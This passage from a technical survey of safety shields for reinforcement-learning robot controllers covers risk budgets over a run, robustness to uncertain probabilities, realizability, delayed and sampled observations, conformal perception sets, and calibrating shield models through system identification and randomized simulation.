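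The evidence on safety itself is weaker. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the score, reasoning that only unsafe states carry a penalty, so a negative score proves some risk, but a positive score does not rule out risk. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. In states where no action does, the shield uses its fallback, and the threshold no longer holds.

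### Risk that adds up over a run

Intervals correct the estimate for each action, but they do not stop risk from accumulating over a run. In a small task from Heck and colleagues, for example, a run has three steps and a total risk limit of 20%. In each of the first two steps, the robot chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk. The last step carries a 10% risk whatever the robot does.

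Taking one optional risk gives 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both gives 27.1%, which exceeds it. A 20% threshold checked at each step allows both because, as in the earlier four-step task, the shield does not record the risk the robot has already taken.

Heck and colleagues propose keeping that record as a budget. Let $R(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state $s$, let $R(s,a)$ be the same after action $a$, and let ν be the limit. The shield allows an action as long as

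$$\sum_k \Pr(\text{the run so far up to step } k)\,\big(R(s_k,a_k) - R(s_k)\big) \le \nu - R(s_0)$$

The budget in the example is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first optional risk uses 9 of them. The second would use 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, but only 1 remains, so the shield blocks it.

This version can still fail because it assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible in every situation the run did not visit. In the earlier example with two equally likely states and a 50% limit, the fatal action uses exactly 50 points of the budget in either state, so the shield allows it in both. Assuming instead that the controller would have acted as dangerously as possible in the unvisited situations makes the shield provably safe, but in the experiments this shield allowed no more than one that tolerates no avoidable risk. Heck and colleagues call the first version optimistic and the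 second pessimistic, referring to assumptions about the controller's unseen choices rather than the model's probabilities.

Heck and colleagues' main proposal lies between the two. They call a safe shield saturated if it could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the two-state example, a shield that permits the fatal action in one state and forbids it in the other is saturated, and so is one that does the reverse. To approach such a shield, the algorithm starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the controller's choices in different situations. It adds a choice only if the worst controller that the enlarged shield would permit still respects the limit. The order of the log affects the result, since each choice permitted early can leave less room for risk in later ones. The log can also grow during operation, but only between runs, because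 Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield in the middle of a run can let unsafe policies through.

In a simulated drone delivery task, a controller trained only for reward broke the safety rule in 24.0% of runs, above the 20% limit. A shield with a per-step threshold allowed all the controller's actions, so it didn't reduce the violations. The shield built from logs reduced them to 20.0% of runs while allowing 65.6% of actions, whereas a shield that tolerated no avoidable risk allowed 20.7% of actions. With a controller that acted at random, these two shields both allowed 72.2% of actions, probably because random runs seldom repeat a situation in the log.

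These shields need the exact transition probabilities, which nobody has for a physical robot. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine a budget for the whole run with uncertain probabilities. The robot starts with a budget $y$ equal to the permitted risk. With each action $a$, the controller also assigns a new budget $v(s')$ to every state that might follow, and the shield accepts the pair if

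$$\max_{T\in T_I}\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s') \le y \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the risk from $s'$ if the robot behaves as safely as it can under the least favourable probabilities. A state that violates the specification requires a budget of 1. Since the expected budget never rises, the probability of ending up in such a state cannot exceed the starting budget.

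Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy under this shield is safe for all probabilities in the set, and that with an exact β the shield sacrifices none of the performance that such safe policies can achieve. This is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can be both safe and fully permissive, because here the controller supplies the missing information. In the two-state example, it must choose beforehand which state receives a budget of 1 and which receives 0. A policy trained in simulation without this shield doesn't make that choice, so another component would have to.

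The experiments simulated two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. Shields computed from the most likely probabilities, without intervals, often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it every time and approached the performance of a shield with full knowledge as the samples increased. Each result comes from 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, too few to confirm a risk of a few percent, so the case for the robust shields depends mainly on the theorem.

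### When no allowed action remains

Widening the margin can leave a shield with no safe command to choose. Suppose the robot's sensor detects obstacles only within 0.40 m. If the model assumes a braking deceleration of 2.0 m/s², a robot moving at 1.0 m/s needs 0.25 m to stop and can always stop in time. If the model instead allows any deceleration from 1.2 to 2.0 m/s², the required distance grows to 0.417 m, so when an obstacle appears at 0.40 m, no command meets the requirement. Full braking, the fallback action, will often still succeed, but the shield can no longer guarantee it. Checking for this before deployment lets the designer avoid the problem by limiting the robot's speed to about 0.98 m/s.

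For the budget-based shield, it is enough to compare β in the starting state with the permitted risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if β is at most the permitted risk, the robot can always continue within the shield's rules. If β is higher, they cannot construct a shield, and the designer has to collect more data or accept a higher risk. They could not construct one for a slippery version of Pac-Man, because too few samples left the intervals too wide.

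For continuous states and commands, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check a property called realizability before deployment. A set of rules is satisfiable if some combination of situation and action obeys it. It is realizable if every situation has an action that does:

$$\text{for all observations } o \text{ and shield memories } m \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \varphi(a,o,m)$$

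where φ stands for the rules. The check uses an extension of linear temporal logic that can handle real numbers. With such numbers the question is undecidable in general, and Kim and colleagues make it decidable by restricting the rules to those whose relevant next values follow directly from the current state and action.

Their test case was a simulated robot that finds its way to a target without a map, using laser distance readings. One group of rules prevents collisions by limiting turns and forward steps near obstacles. With these rules alone, some policies oscillated on the spot until time ran out, so the researchers added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. The two kinds of rule can conflict when the only action that avoids a collision is one the robot has just taken.

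Kim and colleagues ran the robot for 500 episodes with each of several settings for the length of the memory and the coarseness of the action grid. With a coarse grid, the shield ran out of actions in 31 episodes when the memory was short and in 336 when it was longest. With the longest memory and the finest grid, it never ran out, but the realizability check showed that it could. Someone relying on testing alone would have approved this setting, even though 500 episodes without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one in 170 episodes.

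With settings that passed the check, the collision rate of four trained policies fell from 1–4% to zero. The fifth policy, which received no laser readings, had collided in 78% of runs and still collided in about 1% under the complete shield, because some obstacles fell between the laser beams. Realizability only guarantees that there is an action that is safe according to the readings, so the robot can still hit obstacles that the lasers miss.

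The method also has a limit that matters for heavier or faster machines. It assumes deterministic dynamics and demands a safe action in every situation. The simulated robot can meet that demand because it moves in separate steps and has no momentum. A robot travelling at 1.0 m/s with 0.1 m to go has no safe action under any of the braking rates considered here. For such machines, the check has to cover only the states the shield promises to stay in, and it has to include the disturbances:

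$$\text{for all } x \in Z \text{ there is a } u \text{ such that for all } w \in W:\ f(x,u,w) \in Z$$

An engineer can also use robust control invariance to test a finished shield. The region with the 0.417 m limit passes, because full braking at any rate from 1.2 m/s² upwards keeps the robot inside it. The original region, with its limit of 0.25 m, fails. If the robot starts 0.25 m from the wall at 1.0 m/s and brakes at 1.2 m/s² for 0.1 s, it is then 0.156 m from the wall and moving at 0.88 m/s, but the region's minimum distance at that speed is 0.194 m. The test would have revealed the fault before the robot moved, but only if someone had known to enter 1.2 m/s² as the lower limit on braking.

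## Handling delayed, sampled and uncertain state information

The 0.417 m limit protects the robot only if the shield has the current distance to the wall and its command reaches the brakes at once. On a physical robot, both the measurement and the command are delayed. A laser scanner takes time to complete a scan, and software takes more time to turn the scan into a position. The position then travels over a network to the shield, which takes time to compute its answer, and the motors respond with a further lag. Computation alone can be slow, since a single simulated check in the quadruped trials may have taken almost 0.3 s.

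Suppose the delays on the wheeled robot add up to 0.15 s. It approaches the wall at 1.0 m/s, and the shield orders full braking when the distance reading falls to 0.417 m. The robot covers another 0.15 m before the brakes take hold, which leaves 0.267 m. On the floor that allows a deceleration of 1.4 m/s², it needs 0.357 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.50 m/s. Without the delay, the same shield would have stopped it 0.06 m short of the wall.

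If the robot keeps a constant speed $v$ during a delay of τ seconds, the required distance becomes

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 1.0 m/s, with the worst-case braking rate of 1.2 m/s², the delay increases the required distance from 0.417 to 0.567 m. The delay term is proportional to speed and the braking term to speed squared, so the delay accounts for a larger share of the distance at low speeds. Below 0.36 m/s, this robot needs more room for the delay than for braking. With the sensor that detects obstacles only within 0.40 m, the delay lowers the speed limit from about 0.98 to just under 0.82 m/s.

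The formula is wrong if the robot changes speed during the delay. A distance of 0.417 m is enough if the pending commands are full braking, but even 0.567 m is too short if they accelerate the robot. The shield must therefore use both the last observed state and every command sent since.

### Solving the game without the current state

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds the delay into the safety game. With a delay of δ steps, the shield has the state from δ steps ago and the δ actions sent since, but not the environment's moves over those steps. It may allow an action only if the action is safe in every state the robot could now be in.

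The algorithm, which builds on one by Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, solves the ordinary game and then adds one step of delay at a time. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, his doctoral thesis, describes each round in detail. Let $a_1,\dots,a_d$ be the actions already sent, oldest first, and let $N(s,a_1)$ contain every state that can follow $s$ after $a_1$. The allowed actions are then

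$$A_d(s;\,a_1,\dots,a_d) = \bigcap_{s'\in N(s,a_1)} A_{d-1}(s';\,a_2,\dots,a_d)$$

Once the oldest action has taken effect, the remaining game has one step less delay, and the algorithm has already solved it. The shield cannot observe which $s'$ the environment chose, so it keeps only the actions that are allowed for every possible $s'$. If no actions remain, the algorithm also removes the earlier choices that lead to this situation.

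A small grid world in the thesis shows the effect. The robot moves one field or stays put, after which the environment may push it one field in any direction. The delay is one step. The last observation shows the robot directly to the left of a forbidden field, and the shield has already sent the command "up". The environment may push the robot once after this move and once after the next, so the two moves together must take it at least three fields from the forbidden one. Only "up" or "left" as the next action does this. Staying put would leave the robot two fields away, and two pushes could cover that distance.

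The computation grows with the number of possible queues. With three actions, each state has three queues at a delay of one step and 27 at three steps. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give a worst-case complexity of $|S|^\delta$ for $|S|$ states. In practice, the algorithm avoids much of this computation. After each round, it discards the states that the shield cannot keep safe, because the shield cannot keep them safe at any longer delay either. A shield can also use less memory by storing only the latest μ actions, but Cano Córdoba proves that it must then stay at least δ − μ + 1 steps from leaving the winning region.

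### Choosing the replacement action

When several actions are allowed, a post-shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two scores for the states an action may lead to. Robustness is the number of steps on the shortest path to an unsafe state. Controllability is the longest delay at which the shield could still keep the robot safe, starting from that state. Since the current state is unknown, the shield averages the score over the states that the queued actions could have produced and picks the action with the highest average. When averaging, the shield treats all the environment's moves as equally likely, which affects only the choice among safe actions.

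The two scores usually agree, but Cano Córdoba proves that they can differ by any amount. If the environment has only one possible move in every state, the shield can work out exactly where the robot is, so even a state right next to failure can tolerate any delay. If the environment can instead choose between two branches on which opposite actions are fatal, a shield that must commit to an action before it learns the branch cannot guarantee safety, even if failure is many steps away.

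To compare the rules, the researchers simulated a robot that collects treasures in a grid world while a child chases it. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Treasures: pre-shield | Treasures: robustness | Treasures: controllability | Interventions: pre-shield | Interventions: robustness | Interventions: controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 117.4 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
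| 1 | 36.0 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 150.4 | 107.5 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 34.6 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 160.1 | 114.1 | 106.9 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 182.2 | 122.0 | 122.7 |

A delay of three steps reduced the robot's score by between a third and two fifths. Controllability needed fewer interventions than robustness at short delays, but not at three steps. This is probably because the researchers capped controllability at three. A shield built for a three-step delay only lets the robot reach states that score three, so controllability ranks all allowed actions equally. Robustness takes much less computation, since it needs one search through the game instead of a solution for every delay up to the cap.

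### Delays in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a more reckless version of its standard driver. At an uncontrolled intersection, the shield had to avoid another car whatever that car did. The game divided distance into steps of 2 m and time into steps of 0.5 s, so delays of up to three steps meant observations up to 1.5 s old. The researchers overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power to allow for the difference between this coarse game and CARLA's continuous motion.

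The car avoided a collision in every scenario tested, but the paper does not state how many there were. It plots the interventions over time instead of reporting a rate. With no delay, the shield braked once, continuously, until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it started earlier and switched on and off several times, because it repeatedly braked for possible behaviour by the other car that did not occur. Some of this is over-blocking caused by the delay, but the experiment does not measure how much.

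In a second scenario, pedestrians near a crossing could move 1 m in any direction per step. The safety rule was never broken, but the game occasionally reached states with no allowed action, which the researchers attribute to discretization errors. In those states, the proof no longer guaranteed the car's safety. Computing the shield took about a second in both scenarios without delay. With a three-step delay, it took 167 s for the intersection and 119 s for the crossing.

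The guarantee also depends on the assumed worst-case delay. Cano Córdoba notes that the shield's behaviour is undefined once the real system deviates from the game that models it. This happens when a message arrives later than the model permits.

### Between two control samples

Even with no delay, a digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. A robot that moves at 1.0 m/s and reads its distance from the wall every 0.1 s travels 10 cm between readings. At 0.60 m it meets the 0.567 m requirement, but if it keeps its speed, the next reading will be 0.50 m. The shield therefore has to test where the command will take the robot by the next reading, so here it must brake at any reading below 0.667 m.

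Testing the next sample is still not enough if the robot can leave the safe set and return between samples. Suppose the robot has to stay at least 0.20 m from the centre of a post. If two sampled positions are 10 cm apart and both are 0.20 m from the centre, the robot is 0.194 m away halfway along the straight line between them. At twice the speed, the samples are 20 cm apart and the closest distance drops to 0.173 m.

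*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) closes this gap with a condition of the same form as the tightened barrier above. At the next sample, $h$ must exceed its usual lower limit by a buffer large enough to cover the worst dip between samples. Any held command that satisfies this condition keeps the system safe at all times. The buffer is typically small because control periods are short. For the post, 7 mm would cover the dip at 1.0 m/s.

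The alternative is to let the system leave the safe set slightly. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a system stays within a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding commands is small enough, which fast sampling helps to ensure. A designer can therefore place the nominal boundary a little inside the real one. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) uses a backup controller to build a barrier that accounts for both held commands and state uncertainty, and tests it on a simulated Segway.

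### Predicting past the delay

Filters for continuous commands usually handle delay by prediction instead of solving a larger game. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, consider a system whose motion at time $t$ depends on the command issued τ seconds earlier. A new command cannot affect the robot before $t+\tau$, so the shield should judge it by the state the robot will have reached by then:

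$$x_p(t) = x(t) + \int_0^{\tau} f\big(x(t+s),\,u(t+s-\tau)\big)\,ds$$

Every command inside the integral has already been sent, so the shield can compute $x_p$ from the current state, its stored commands and the model $f$. The predicted state responds to new commands without delay, so the shield can apply an existing delay-free filter to $x_p$, as *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) shows. For the robot and the wall, a current distance of 0.567 m with 0.15 s of cruising commands yet to take effect gives a predicted distance of 0.417 m, so the prediction and the enlarged requirement give the same boundary.

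The integral returns a single state, whereas the delayed game accounts for every state the environment could have produced. This makes prediction fast enough for systems with continuous states, but the guarantee holds only if the prediction is exact. The guarantee also cannot cover the first τ seconds of operation, when the robot is still executing commands from before the shield took over.

Kiss and colleagues tested the method in a simulated cruise-control task. A car travelling at 20 m/s approached another that was 105 m ahead and moving at a constant 14 m/s. Commands to the following car took effect after 1.2 s. A filter that did not account for the delay broke both the distance rule and the limit on acceleration, because it reacted too late and then overcorrected. With exact prediction, the car moved as it would have without delay.

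When the shield assumed a delay of 0.6 s, half the true value, the car broke the distance rule again. An extra margin that grows near the boundary of the safe set prevented this. The theorem behind the margin guarantees that the car stays within the original safe set if the prediction error's effect on the command stays below a chosen bound, and otherwise only within a larger set. The result for the wrong delay comes from one simulated scenario, so it does not show how large the margin must be on a real car.

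A margin can also leave the shield with no valid command, as it did for the robot whose sensor range was only 0.40 m. Here, the distance rule may require harder braking than the braking limit allows. Kiss and colleagues derive a condition for checking whether both rules can be satisfied at once, and warn that rules that are compatible without the extra margin may conflict once it is added.

### When the estimated state is wrong

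A recent reading can still be wrong, particularly if a neural network inferred it from a camera image. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to replace the network's single best guess with a set of plausible states. Researchers also use this statistical method to bound errors in a robot's dynamics.

The method needs calibration images that the network did not train on and whose true states are known. In its standard form, it records the probability the network gave to the true state of each image, then sets a cut-off that all but roughly a share α of the images meet. During operation, the set $C(o)$ for an image $o$ contains every state whose probability reaches the cut-off. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, then

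$$\Pr\big(s \in C(o)\big) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and the shield uses}\qquad \text{allowed}(o) = \bigcap_{s\in C(o)} \text{allowed}(s)$$

As in the delayed game, an action has to be safe for every state the robot might be in. In the example of the robot and the wall, the action has to be safe at the shortest distance in the set. The designer doesn't need a model of how the camera produces images, which would be very hard to write.

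The coverage statement is an average over images, so the sets may miss the true state more often in poor light than in good light. The chance of at least one miss also grows with the length of a run. If misses were independent and coverage were exactly 95%, every set would contain the true state in only about 21% of 30-step runs, compared with about 86% at 99.5% coverage. A miss doesn't necessarily cause a failure, because the action may still be safe.

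The case study was an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, stood in for the aircraft in the Gazebo simulator and supplied 5,500 camera images. The network sorted each image into one of 15 combinations of sideways position and heading. Scarbro and colleagues measured how often the network produced each set of states and put these frequencies into a probabilistic model of the aircraft. They used that model to calculate the chances of failure over up to 30 steps, so the results do not come from driving the robot under the shield, even in simulation.

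Higher coverage reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but it also produced larger sets and more situations in which the shield allowed no action, leaving the aircraft stuck. This can happen when a set includes positions near both the left and right edges, which require opposite turns. With 95% coverage, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than under an ordinary shield that used only the network's best estimate. With 99% or 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than under the ordinary shield. Part of the lower failure rate at these settings is an artefact of the model, which ends a run as soon as the aircraft gets stuck. A real aircraft would then need a fallback action such as stopping, which the study does not include.

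The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, whereas a shielded aircraft visits some positions much more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch prevents them from proving the safety guarantee they want for each action. They suggest collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but have not tested this. Moving to hardware would add another mismatch, because coverage measured on Gazebo images does not extend to a physical camera with glare, motion blur or a dirty lens.

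## Calibrating the shield model with measurements and randomized simulation

The wall example has so far assumed a braking rate between 1.2 and 2.0 m/s² and a delay of 0.15 s. Engineers can get such figures by measuring the robot or by running a simulator with many different settings.

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between simulator and robot as the difference between a policy's performance on the two. A shield needs a more detailed measure because it has to judge commands from any controller. It needs an upper bound, for every state and command it might allow, on how far the robot can end up from the model's prediction.

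### Fitting a model to recorded motion

System identification estimates a model's parameters from recorded motion. Engineers begin by exciting the robot, which means sending commands that make each parameter's effect visible. A robot that only cruises reveals nothing about its brakes, so the tests must include hard stops. The engineers record the commands $u_k$ and states $x_k$, then choose the parameters θ that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible:

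$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \big\|x_{k+1} - f(x_k,u_k,\theta)\big\|^2$$

Finally, they inspect the residuals, the errors that remain at the best fit. If the residuals follow a pattern, the model probably lacks something.

For example, a robot with a 0.15 s delay needs 0.507 m to stop from 1.0 m/s on a floor that allows braking at 1.4 m/s². An engineer who leaves out the delay and tests only at that speed will fit a braking rate of 0.99 m/s², with residuals close to zero. But from 0.5 m/s, this model predicts a stopping distance of 0.127 m, while the robot needs 0.164 m. Tests at several speeds would have revealed the error, since no single braking rate fits them all.

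Even a model with the right structure doesn't supply a safe bound. Suppose ten stops give decelerations of 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.7, 1.7, 1.8, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 m/s². The least-squares estimate of a constant is the mean, 1.7 m/s². With no delay, a shield that uses this value starts braking 0.294 m from the wall at 1.0 m/s, which is too late in four of the ten cases. A thousand stops with the same scatter would give the mean to within about 0.01 m/s², but the robot would still hit the wall about as often because the deceleration would vary just as much from stop to stop.

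The scatter of repeated estimates is also an unreliable guide to their error, as a robot-arm experiment shows. In *Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference*, Jaszczuk and Figueroa (2025) estimated the mass and centre of mass of unknown loads on a seven-joint Franka arm, using only the torque sensors in its joints. From 200 ms of readings, a neural network trained on 350 simulated runs produces a first estimate, and a statistical fit then adjusts it until the predicted torques agree with the measured ones. The fit took 226 ms on average. Each row of the table gives the mean and standard deviation of ten trials, and the true centre of mass was always 0.13 m along the hand's axis.

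| True mass (kg) | Estimated mass (kg) | Estimated position along the axis (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.380 ± 0.018 | 0.13 ± 0.04 |
| 0.500 | 0.511 ± 0.031 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |
| 0.700 | 0.681 ± 0.019 | 0.14 ± 0.02 |
| 0.900 | 0.861 ± 0.024 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
| 1.100 | 1.053 ± 0.018 | 0.00 ± 0.04 |
| 1.290 | 1.269 ± 0.008 | 0.00 ± 0.06 |

A margin of two standard deviations around the mean estimate would have missed the true mass for three of the six loads. Jaszczuk and Figueroa note that joint friction, which their model leaves out, can bias the torque readings. Repeating a measurement does not remove a constant bias. The position errors for the two heaviest loads come from poor excitation. Those loads hung so close to the hand's axis that they barely twisted it, so the torques contained little information about their position along the axis. Changing the hand's orientation could make that position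 measurable.

The estimates were still accurate enough for the controller to return the arm to its target position or path in all experiments. A controller can tolerate estimation errors because feedback keeps correcting the motion, but a shield that treats the estimate as exact loses its safety guarantee.

### The smallest disturbance set that contains the data

Instead of the best single model, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, look for the smallest uncertainty that explains every recording. Let $W$ again be the disturbance set, and let $V$ be the set of measurement errors. For each test $m$, the model starts from the recorded state, applies the recorded commands and computes a reachable set $R_m[k]$, which contains every output that $W$ and $V$ allow at step $k$. The model is reachset conformant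 if every recorded output $y_m[k]$ lies in its set. Identification then means solving

$$\min_{W,V}\ \sum_m\sum_k \text{size}(R_m[k]) \qquad\text{such that}\qquad y_m[k]\in R_m[k]\ \text{ for all } m,k$$

The size of a set is the sum of the side lengths of the box around it. Without the minimisation, an enormous $W$ would pass the test, and a shield built on it would block almost everything.

For a linear model, the problem is easy to solve. Subtracting the disturbance-free prediction from each recording leaves an error that depends only on $W$ and $V$, so all tests can share one sequence of reachable sets. If the engineer fixes the shapes of $W$ and $V$ and solves only for their centres and scales, the size and the containment conditions are both linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can find the smallest sets.

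The smallest deceleration range that covers all ten stops is 1.4 to 2.0 m/s². With this range, the shield would start braking at 0.357 m instead of 0.294 m, early enough for every recorded stop.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on a six-joint Schunk arm. They recorded 33 minutes of motion at 4 ms intervals and treated every sample as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. They then compared models that included or left out the control system's observer (the software that estimates joint speeds) and communication delay.

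With neither part in the model, explaining the data required an acceleration disturbance of up to 2.20 rad/s² in either direction at the first joint. With both, the required disturbance fell to 0.76 rad/s², and the reachable sets shrank to about a fifteenth of their former size. Much of the apparent disturbance was therefore predictable behaviour that the simpler model had left out. A better model can reduce a shield's margin without making it less safe on the recorded data.

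The guarantee covers only what the robot did in the tests. When Liu and colleagues used the models to design new controllers, the models without the delay led to settings so aggressive for most joints that the real arm became unstable. All these models were conformant with the original recordings, but the new controllers drove the arm into motions that the recordings did not contain. Liu and colleagues therefore collect new data with each new controller and repeat the identification until the new motion stays inside the predicted sets. With both delay and observer in the model, one round was enough. A shield needs similar tests because it may let a controller work close to the safety boundary, where ordinary recordings contain little data.

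### How many trials a bound needs

At least one recording always lies on the edge of the smallest set, so the next trial can easily fall outside it. If each trial exceeds a bound with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent trials all stay within it is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest exceedance probability that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a clean record:

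$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

Twenty clean trials give an upper limit of 13.9%. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 2,995. The formula also applies if the engineer uses the largest of the $N$ measured errors as the bound. If the engineer uses the data to set both ends of a range, a 1% limit requires 473 trials, and sets with more sides to fit generally need more.

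Even a 1% chance of exceeding the bound in each emergency stop may be too high. If the stops are independent, a robot that makes 100 a day has a 63% chance of exceeding the bound at least once that day.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) sample the difference between the model's prediction and the hardware's motion to find a bound that holds with at least a chosen probability. They then add this bound to the model as a disturbance and use the model to verify controllers in simulation. They demonstrated the method on a quadruped and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a shared test facility. A robust shield could use such a bound as its disturbance set, although its guarantee would then hold only with that probability.

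All these figures assume that the trials are independent and come from the same conditions as later operation. The 497,880 Schunk tests are not independent, because they all come from about 2,000 seconds of motion and overlap almost entirely. Putting their number into the formula would give a limit of about six in a million, which the data could not support and Liu and colleagues do not claim.

For a wheeled robot, most of the variation may come from differences between floors. Three hundred stops on five floors provide only five independent samples of floor conditions. Even if the bound held on all five, up to 45% of the floors the robot may drive on could still exceed it, and that figure assumes the five were a random sample.

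Wear gradually breaks the assumption that conditions still match those measured, and a new floor can break it suddenly. More trials under the old conditions do not help, so the engineer has to measure again after the change.

### Margins from randomized simulators

Running hundreds of hardware trials is slow, and some would be dangerous. Domain randomization uses varied simulations instead, drawing uncertain properties such as mass and friction from chosen ranges before each run. Engineers usually use it to train policies that tolerate variation, but they can also use the spread of outcomes to set the shield's safety margin. They simulate the same command from the same state under many draws and make the disturbance set large enough to contain all the resulting next states.

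The margin has to be based on the extreme outcomes rather than the average. If the braking rate varies evenly between 1.2 and 2.0 m/s², the average stopping distance from 1.0 m/s is 0.319 m. A robot that starts braking at that distance from the wall hits it on 46% of the simulated floors, and it needs 0.417 m to stop in time on all of them. Even so, policy training often requires only that the safety cost, averaged over all simulators, stay within a limit.

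Randomized simulation has another weakness besides averaging. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves that a policy can fail even if every simulator is close to reality. In one version of its example, a robot chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both a reward and a safety cost. In every simulator, the first action leads there with probability 55% and the second with 50%. On the real system, the probabilities are 60% and 55%, and the safety limit is 55%. Training picks the first action because it earns more reward and stays within the limit in simulation, but it exceeds the limit on the real system. Changing how often each simulator appears in training makes no difference, because they all err in the same direction.

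SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization, makes the policy more cautious wherever the simulators disagree. During training, it sends each state and action to $n$ simulators with different parameters and adds the variance of their predictions to the safety cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $c$ is the ordinary safety cost, $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, and λ sets how strongly disagreement counts. The policy must keep the total of this increased cost within the original limit, so it learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends heavily on the unknown parameters. On a quadruped, the disagreement rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

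The method rests on a proof that the real cost cannot exceed the average simulated cost by more than an amount proportional to the distance between simulated and real next states. Nobody can compute that distance without data from the robot, so SPiDR uses the variance in its place. As and colleagues justify this with a second bound, which holds with high probability:

$$\text{distance} \le C_1 \cdot \text{variance} + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{C_3/n} + C_4/n$$

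Adding simulators reduces the last two terms. The remaining term, ε, bounds how far reality may differ from the randomized simulators, and simulation cannot determine it. The safety guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the robot, as a shield's guarantee does.

As and colleagues tested the policies on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, without training them on the hardware. They ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the quadruped. The SPiDR policies met their cost limits on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limits in simulation but clearly exceeded them on the hardware. On the car they also earned less reward, because they often overshot the target.

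The quadruped completed every SPiDR trial without falling. With RAMU, an existing robust training method used at its default settings, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, the safety limit applies to average cost, so individual trials can be unsafe even when the limit is met. The fall rate could also still be substantial after ten trials without a fall, as the formula above shows.

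SPiDR shapes the policy during training, but nothing checks the policy's commands once it is on the robot. SPiDR is therefore not a shield and offers no protection if someone installs a different controller. A shield could run alongside a SPiDR policy and might have to intervene less often, but the hardware trials did not test that combination.

### Effects that no simulator includes

Randomization cannot reveal an effect that is missing from every simulator. If an engineer randomizes the braking rate but leaves out the 0.15 s delay, no simulated stop from 1.0 m/s is longer than 0.417 m, however many runs there are. On the slipperiest floor in the range, the real robot needs 0.567 m to stop. Disagreement among the simulators does not reveal the delay either, because they all omit it. In the extreme case, all the simulators predict the same next state, so their variance is zero however wrong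 they are. As and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.

Such caution can still sometimes help with effects the simulators leave out. In a simulated race-car test, the training simulator lacked some of the physics in the test simulator, and SPiDR was the only method compared that met the safety limit. Its slower, more careful driving may have left enough margin for the missing physics, but there is no guarantee that simulators will disagree where they are all wrong.

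Randomization can also omit the robot's controller. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a humanoid called AIREC in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, then replayed the resulting motions on the physical robot with a 15 kg medical mannequin. The training randomized the starting positions, the person's mass and the goal position, but not the law that turns position commands into joint torques. The simulator used a simple textbook formula for this law, while the physical robot used a different controller whose exact equation the researchers did not know.

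The robot's torques and joint positions diverged from those in the simulation, and the difference grew with joint speed. Adjusting the simulated mass or starting position could not have reproduced the robot's different control law. Miller and colleagues reduced the mismatch by replaying the motions at a third of the training rate.

Other mismatches involved the wheelchair and the robot's own protection system. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so the policy learned to push against it hard enough to tip over a real one. The researchers enlarged the chair's collision shape in simulation, which in effect added a geometric margin, and the contact disappeared. The physical robot also makes an emergency stop when its balance point leaves a 12 cm square, so they added that rule to training. They could not eliminate the safety stops triggered when torques or joint-position errors exceeded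 their limits, which happened often as the robot lowered the mannequin.

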